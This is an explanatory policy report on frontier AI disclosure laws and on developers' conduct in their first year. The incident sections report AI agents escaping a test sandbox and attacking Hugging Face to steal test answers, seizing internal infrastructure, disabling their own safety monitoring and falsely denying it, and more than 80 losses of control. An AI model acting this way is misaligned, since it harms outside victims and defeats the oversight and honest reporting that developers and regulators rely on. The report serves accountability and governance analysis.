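When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The public therefore sees some results as well as the plan, although the developer writes the summary itself. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal assessments public.

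Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

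The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The main differences concern audits, deadlines and fines.

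| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

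The law New York's governor first signed required annual audits, set fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped the audits and the ban and cut the fines in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In both New York and California, negotiations removed mandatory outside checks but kept the publication requirement.

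New York may still go further than California, because its financial regulator can add reporting and publication rules. A bill in the New York State Senate (2026) would also require the regulator to set minimum standards for frameworks, which would limit developers' freedom to promise little.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes some safeguards against lenient auditors. It bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it sends the state the same redacted audit report that it publishes. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who routinely sees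 the full evidence.

California, New York and Illinois all keep incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the public, at least initially. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a confidential channel for the risk summaries in New York, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined summaries of incidents. California's first anonymised incident summary is due in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2029.

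The EU's Code of Practice applies to developers that sign it and relies more on the regulator. Zhu explains that signatories must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. They must also describe how they use a model internally, including to develop or oversee other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

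### Trusting developers and verifying what they say

After vetoing the broader bill SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI. The resulting report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, the government would let developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, but would require them to publish information about those practices. It would also ensure that others can check the information.

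Bommasani and colleagues gave verification as much weight as publication. They recommended protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection and setting up a system for reporting harms. They used examples from consumer products and energy to argue for ways to "independently verify safety claims". Their report did not endorse any bill.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It protects some whistleblowers and requires incident reports, but it doesn't require independent confirmation that a developer followed its framework. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, still thought California needed a stronger system for evaluating models and better access to information about serious incidents.

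Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* objects that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" without verifying compliance. It compares the law with ten principles and finds full alignment with none. Some of its criteria, such as intellectual property rights in training data, have little to do with catastrophes, so the overall score is not a good guide to the law's effect on safety. The complaint about unverified compliance is stronger, though slightly overstated, because developers must also follow their frameworks and publish test results. The public still has to take the developer's word for both.

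Illinois will narrow this gap from 2028. Its auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A developer with undemanding standards could therefore pass easily.

### Scoring what developers publish

Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which Zhu considers the most thorough assessment so far. A regulator can use such scores to see what a framework leaves out. But a developer can raise its score by writing a better document without changing its tests, and a score applies only to the version the researchers read. Stelling and colleagues recognised the second problem, noting that without a changelog, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or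 weakened it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models, including but not limited to safety plans. Its latest edition, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, appeared in December 2025. According to Zhu, the series shows that transparency improved at first and then declined. The latest edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it describes the situation the law was meant to improve, not the law's results. The decline suggests that competition and public rankings had not been enough to keep developers open.

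### Tracing 710 commitments

To study how frameworks change, Zhu collected every public version he could find from the twelve developers, along with whatever each company published about its revisions. Seven had released at least two labelled versions. From those seven developers' frameworks, he chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and compared them commitment by commitment. He counted as a commitment any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

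Each of the dataset's 710 entries tracks one commitment from an earlier version to a later one or records a new commitment. Zhu called a change material if it altered at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. He did not count rewording that left the commitment's force unchanged. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

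Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Material changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 (36%) | Meta's changelog says that its response to a high-risk model changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" |
| The general area, but not the specific change or its direction | 134 (34%) | DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
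| Nothing | 118 (30%) | OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |

By Zhu's strict measure, which combines the last two rows, 64% of material changes were not clearly announced. The lenient measure includes only the last row and gives 30%. The difference matters because a careful reader can use even a vague announcement to find which part of the document to compare.

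A company can publish a lot about a revision without revealing much of what changed. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its move to version 3.0 in February 2026 but clearly announced only 28 of 86 material changes. DeepMind published 358 words about its April 2026 revision and clearly announced 14 of 27. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up commitments to pause development on its own, but it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

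The most complete account of a revision is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one of these five revisions in full and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Readers who relied only on the company's other explanations would have missed two of them.

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take developers little work, since they already know what they edited. A redline alone would help less than a list, because readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Drug trial registries keep every earlier version of a trial's plan, which is another useful precedent. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions.

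Companies also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in one, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

### Did the frameworks become weaker?

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out.

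The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, losses make up about 48% of all material changes, and the rest are additions and improvements. Counting changes does not establish whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a promise to pause development may matter more than several new promises to write reports. Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

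A company that removes a promise from its safety framework may still keep that promise in practice, but breaking it would no longer violate SB 53.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu thinks decoupling could explain this, since an organisation that wants to look safe will say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. He does not claim that anyone meant to hide the changes, and suggests that the staff who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new measures.

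The difference nearly disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% against 30%. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthened commitment altogether as a weakened one, but they described the weakened ones more vaguely. The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthened commitments, and some revisions had very few, such as OpenAI's, which had two.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, in which he changed one. He later had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with him. No second person coded the documents independently, and Zhu wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested.

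Zhu gave a sample of 50 entries to two other Claude models and measured their agreement with him on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but scored about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or only partial. The strict figure and the gap between weakened and strengthened commitments both depend on that distinction.

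The lenient figure is also sensitive to judgement. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed entries and 30% afterwards, while the strict figure moved only from 67% to 64%. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient figure to 20%.

All the AI models used to code the documents were made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Their coding shows no sign of bias towards Anthropic, but agreement among related models is weaker evidence than agreement among people or models from different makers. Zhu has released the documents, coding and instructions, so other researchers can repeat the work. Until someone does, the general conclusion that developers fail to announce many changes clearly is safer than the exact percentages.

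### Before and after January 2026

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The table gives his results, with separate figures for the two companies that have revisions in both periods.

| Measure | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not clearly announced, all companies | 60% | 67% |
| Changes not mentioned at all, all companies | 23% | 35% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |
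| Anthropic: changes not clearly announced | 56% | 67% |
| DeepMind: changes not clearly announced | 75% | 48% |

The first two rows compare three earlier revisions with five later ones, mostly from different companies, so they cannot show that the law made developers less open. Anthropic and DeepMind, which allow a fairer comparison, moved in opposite directions. The figures also leave out Anthropic's redlined revisions, four of which date from 2026. There is no sign of a general improvement, but the law gave developers little reason to list their changes, because it requires a justification and not a list.

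Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework suggests that a legal minimum can weaken a voluntary commitment. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. California and the EU both require an annual review. Less frequent discussions are a small loss, but developers could also reduce other commitments to the legal minimum.

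xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions in the study, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. Among other things, it replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could lie in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. If SB 53 covers xAI and these changes amount to a material modification, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days.

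The law also seems to have produced new documents. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and the framework's wording on updates closely follows the statute. When Anthropic removed a detailed commitment on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a more general one remained in the compliance document. Anthropic keeps a changelog for that document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. If the compliance document is the one that satisfies the law, breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be a violation.

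### What readers with private evidence found

The public knows least about how developers use their models internally, although companies increasingly rely on these models to write code and do AI research. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the risks from this use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what the summaries must say about the use itself. They suggest that developers report, for example, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. Developers could publish general summaries and send sensitive details to regulators.

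Outsiders with private access have found problems that a framework would not reveal. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could truthfully have told the public, both before and after Rein's work, that it monitored its models. British and American government testers also received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The companies used the weaknesses these testers found to strengthen the safeguards, so private scrutiny changed what the developers did in these cases.

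Outsiders can also learn from a company's internal documents. When METR worked with Anthropic on the company's Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic shared existing internal material and answered METR's questions about the risks from its models. Such material can be more revealing than a framework because the company did not write it for outside readers. Charnock and colleagues suggest expanding such arrangements so that trusted outsiders can learn which parts of the training process a developer's models work on and how much autonomy the models have.

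Developers may be reluctant to grant this access because outsiders might find their practices concerning. The Illinois audits will make some outside access compulsory, but they will check whether a developer has followed its own framework. An auditor could correctly find that it had followed every commitment even if its monitoring had weaknesses like those Rein discovered.

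## What AI developers did in the first year of mandatory disclosure

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. By the end of November, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, OpenAI had asked for a stricter law, and California had sued OpenAI. These individual cases can show that something is possible, such as a serious incident that no disclosure rule covers, but not how common it is or what would have happened without the law.

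### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, saw no sign of these safeguards and accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

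The Midas Project thought that high cybersecurity risk was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI replied that a model also needed long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

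The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but the case centred on a different event, so the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex remains an accusation.

OpenAI's published framework and safety report were enough for the Midas Project to make its accusation within days of the release. But OpenAI had written the promise, interpreted it and run the tests used to decide whether it applied. The company has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, which outsiders could not check from the published documents. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

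Clarifying a framework in a safety report can have nearly the same effect as editing the framework. SB 53 requires a published justification only for a "material modification", and a company can argue that a clarification is not a modification. OpenAI at least stated its interpretation openly, but the interpretation would have been more convincing if OpenAI had clarified the wording before it had a model whose release depended on it.

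### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have been isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI had given these agents a cybersecurity test, and they were trying to steal the answers. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

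OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role in the attack on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Hugging Face had also told the FBI, according to an August letter to Altman from the attorneys general of 15 other states (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

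OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the incident quiet. Its disclosure is weak evidence of candour, as is the reporting of an automatic shutdown at a French reactor, which a manager cannot hide. But the company did more than confirm its role. At a security conference in August, its staff described how the agents had worked together, and outside investigators published details too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Those two companies may have wanted to be open, or may have expected journalists to ask.

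The delay in noticing limits what any reporting duty can achieve, because a developer can report only the incidents it knows about:

share reported = share noticed × share of noticed incidents that the developer reports

If a developer notices half of its incidents and reports 80% of those, the regulator hears about 40% of all incidents. A heavier fine for failing to report could raise that share to 50% at most. Raising it further would require better monitoring, which SB 53 does not specify.

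### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps to explain why. It covers four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
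2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agents at Hugging Face were plainly out of OpenAI's control, but the law counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth situation does not require an injury, but the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

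An event at OpenAI seems closer to the fourth situation. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The public cannot tell whether the company reported the event to the state, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential.

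The threshold excludes the events regulators could learn the most from. Aviation and nuclear regulators collect reports of near misses so that they can learn about hazards before people die. If the rule had covered every escape from a test environment, California would have learned about a weakness before it led to a disaster. But an office new to the subject would also have received many more reports, some trivial.

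State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the law's narrower scope and thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Developers send the state confidential summaries of internal risk, which might have mentioned the agents. However, a developer can choose any reasonable schedule for sending them, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. OpenAI could have warned officials in a summary written before July if it had recognised the danger and treated testing as internal use. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because they cannot read the summaries.

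### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

In August 2025, while legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. On 21 August 2026, the company asked the state to make SB 53 stricter.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Both changes would require developers to take specific measures as well as disclose how they manage risk.

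The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but its definition of a serious incident is narrow because it concerns attacks on other organisations. California alleged in its later lawsuit that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The proposed monitoring duty might not cover such an incident, although the cybersecurity requirements could make one less likely.

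OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", but it also had commercial reasons. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its rivals. The executive Darren Kimura thought smaller competitors might struggle to absorb these costs (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These motives don't make the proposal wrong, because a company will find it easier to keep safety measures that slow it down if its competitors must adopt them too.

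### Nineteen published cases and more than 80 losses of control

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). A month later, California Attorney General Bonta wrote in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

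If all 19 published cases are among those 80, the public had heard about fewer than one in four. The two counts may not be comparable, though, because one published case could include several losses of control, and an agent can misbehave without escaping control. The figure of 80 is also the state's account of what OpenAI told it, and it does not distinguish brief lapses from serious attacks.

Even so, outsiders rarely get any estimate of how many incidents a company has left unpublished. This one came from the attorney general's investigation, not from a report that SB 53 required. Bonta had formally demanded information from OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* holds that the purpose of SB 53 is to generate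 evidence. If so, ordinary investigative powers served that purpose better in this case than the new disclosure duties did.

The dates of the published cases also show that counting disclosures can be misleading. Late summer and autumn look like the worst part of the year if cases are dated by when OpenAI published them, but May and June were worse by when the incidents happened. The company may not yet have found or published later incidents. The July attack gave OpenAI a reason to search its records, so the number of known incidents rose after the company had begun to strengthen its safeguards.

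In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, told the government slowly, or both. A lower reporting threshold in California would not by itself have solved the problem, because developers report incidents to Californian officials. The organisation whose system an agent has entered is usually the one that most needs to know, because it can change its passwords and look for missing data, which a regulator in another country cannot do for it.

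### California's lawsuit

On 16 November Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's two main legal entities. He sued under two older, broader laws instead of seeking SB 53's fines. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law covers activities that harm or endanger the whole community.

Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

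The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take any profits from the alleged practices and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. Each penalty would be 1/400 of SB 53's maximum fine, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users.

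OpenAI denies that it has been careless or secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while Pusateri described the company's engagement with the attorney general as constructive.

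The main claims from the year have very different standing.

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies agree |
| The attack was below SB 53's reporting threshold | A state emergency official | The state's public position, not a court ruling |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The attorney general, citing OpenAI | An admission as the state describes it |
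| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | The Midas Project | OpenAI disputes it |
| OpenAI did not run the monitoring it had promised | The attorney general | An allegation that the state has yet to prove |
| OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public | The attorney general | An allegation that the state has yet to prove |

Pusateri suggested that other companies could also have a serious problem with escaping agents. That would not be much of a defence to the charge of deception if the state can prove that OpenAI promised monitoring and did not provide it. It would matter more to the nuisance claim, where a court may ask what a careful developer would have done.

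### How published words become a standard, and why firms may say less

No California law specifies how closely a developer must monitor its agents during a test, but the deception claim does not require one. If a company says it monitors its models continuously, the state can judge the company's conduct against that statement, as it can with a privacy policy.

Mandatory disclosure gives lawyers more statements to compare. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns companies of a "dual misrepresentation risk". If a company's filings under AI laws differ from its investor presentations, earnings calls or marketing, it could be liable under both the AI law and securities or consumer law. Cooley adds that the legal theory is old, but the volume and detail of the records are new.

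A safety promise may be enforceable even if the regulator never uses SB 53, which is a point in favour of publication. But liability for false statements can penalise the safer company. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every test and monitors 80% of them, while another promises "appropriate oversight" and monitors 20%. Only the first has clearly made a false statement, although the second is more dangerous. The easiest way for the first company to avoid liability is to promise less.

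OpenAI's experience in 2026 could teach companies to keep their safety commitments vague. When critics accused it of breaking its framework in February, ambiguous wording gave it a defence. In November, the state used OpenAI's more definite assurances against it. SB 53 requires a framework to cover listed topics, so a company cannot omit them entirely, but it can cover them vaguely.

The nuisance claim weakens this incentive because it concerns conduct. If a court accepts that testing dangerous agents without adequate containment is a public nuisance, a developer that does so would be liable even if it had promised nothing. That claim may matter more for safety than the deception claim, because if only the deception claim succeeds, developers will be able to protect themselves most easily through careful wording.

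Voluntary incident reports raise a separate problem, because a company that publishes them gives prosecutors more to quote than a rival that has the same problems and publishes nothing. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to Altman in August quoted OpenAI's own account of the attack when they warned that it might have broken consumer-protection law. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

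American pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA get some protection from punishment, but SB 53 gives developers no comparable immunity for voluntarily reporting an incident. Broad immunity would be hard to defend, because the aviation scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and Hugging Face suffered a real attack. A narrower rule could protect companies that promptly report escapes that harmed nobody, while leaving them liable for harm to others. Staying silent also has risks. One of the state's main grievances in Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

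The August letter could also discourage testing. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it ran them safely. Developers use such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, so a company that stopped them for long would know less about its models and have less to disclose.

### Outside evaluators and departing staff

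On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its work from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, whose staff had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. They will evaluate OpenAI's model behaviour, safeguards and monitoring systems.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The staff will examine training, testing and the models' use inside OpenAI. This arrangement lets outsiders observe a developer's work more directly than anything SB 53 requires. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could publicly describe the limits of its access, so readers will be able to judge how much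 weight to give a favourable report, which readers of an ordinary audit often cannot do.

Evaluators have narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman promised them in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The evaluators can publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

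OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are reasonable answers for a pilot programme. But staff often know which problem an outsider should look for, as the crews at RAF Kinloss knew about the Nimrod's fuel leaks. They may not mention it if the company must first approve the conversation.

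The sequence of events behind the programme fits pressure from a rival and from public alarm better than it fits a response to a disclosure law. Altman made the September pledge after Anthropic had made a similar one, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. Bonta's investigation was already public by then, so the threat of legal action may have contributed, but neither the lawsuit nor SB 53 seems to have been the main cause.

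Some of the people best placed to compare OpenAI's documents with its practice left in the autumn. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). The company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's role gives his criticism weight, but criticism of the company's culture does not show that any particular report was false.

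OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later said the company was quietly abandoning the promise of employee-like access, which he called an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be less willing to tell outsiders when the company's practice differs from a published document.

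### What a year without a comparison group can show

The clearest sign that a published plan affected OpenAI's conduct came in August, when OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. It paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. This is how a framework should work, because a company that sets a threshold in advance finds it harder to ignore the result. In late September OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, but for only six days, according to the state's complaint.

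Both pauses came after the Hugging Face attack, which gave OpenAI strong reasons to be careful regardless of its framework. OpenAI had also published its framework before any law required one, so even if the framework caused the August pause, the mandate may not have.

Researchers cannot measure SB 53's effect by comparing developers, because the law began to apply to all the largest ones on the same day. The companies it leaves out are much smaller and do not train similar models. A comparison with 2025 would not help much either, because models became far better at hacking after that. Suppose the law had prevented a third of escapes, while more capable models made escapes twice as common. The total would still have risen by a third, and the law would have looked useless or harmful.

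The concentration of known incidents at OpenAI does not show that it was the most dangerous developer. It had a victim that detected the attack, a state investigation and a long list of published cases. A competitor with weaker monitoring and less publicity could have had more escapes but fewer known incidents. Any successes of the disclosure mandates would be even harder to see, since a developer that fixed a test environment because it had to describe its security in a framework would probably not have announced the fault.

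Outsiders can make use of published frameworks, as the Midas Project did when it used one to challenge a release within days. SB 53 does not ensure that the state hears about serious losses of control, because it did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. To learn whether escapes are becoming rarer, researchers would need the date and severity of each of the more than 80 losses of control and the number of tests OpenAI ran each month. They could then calculate escapes per thousand tests and see whether the rate fell after the company changed its safeguards.
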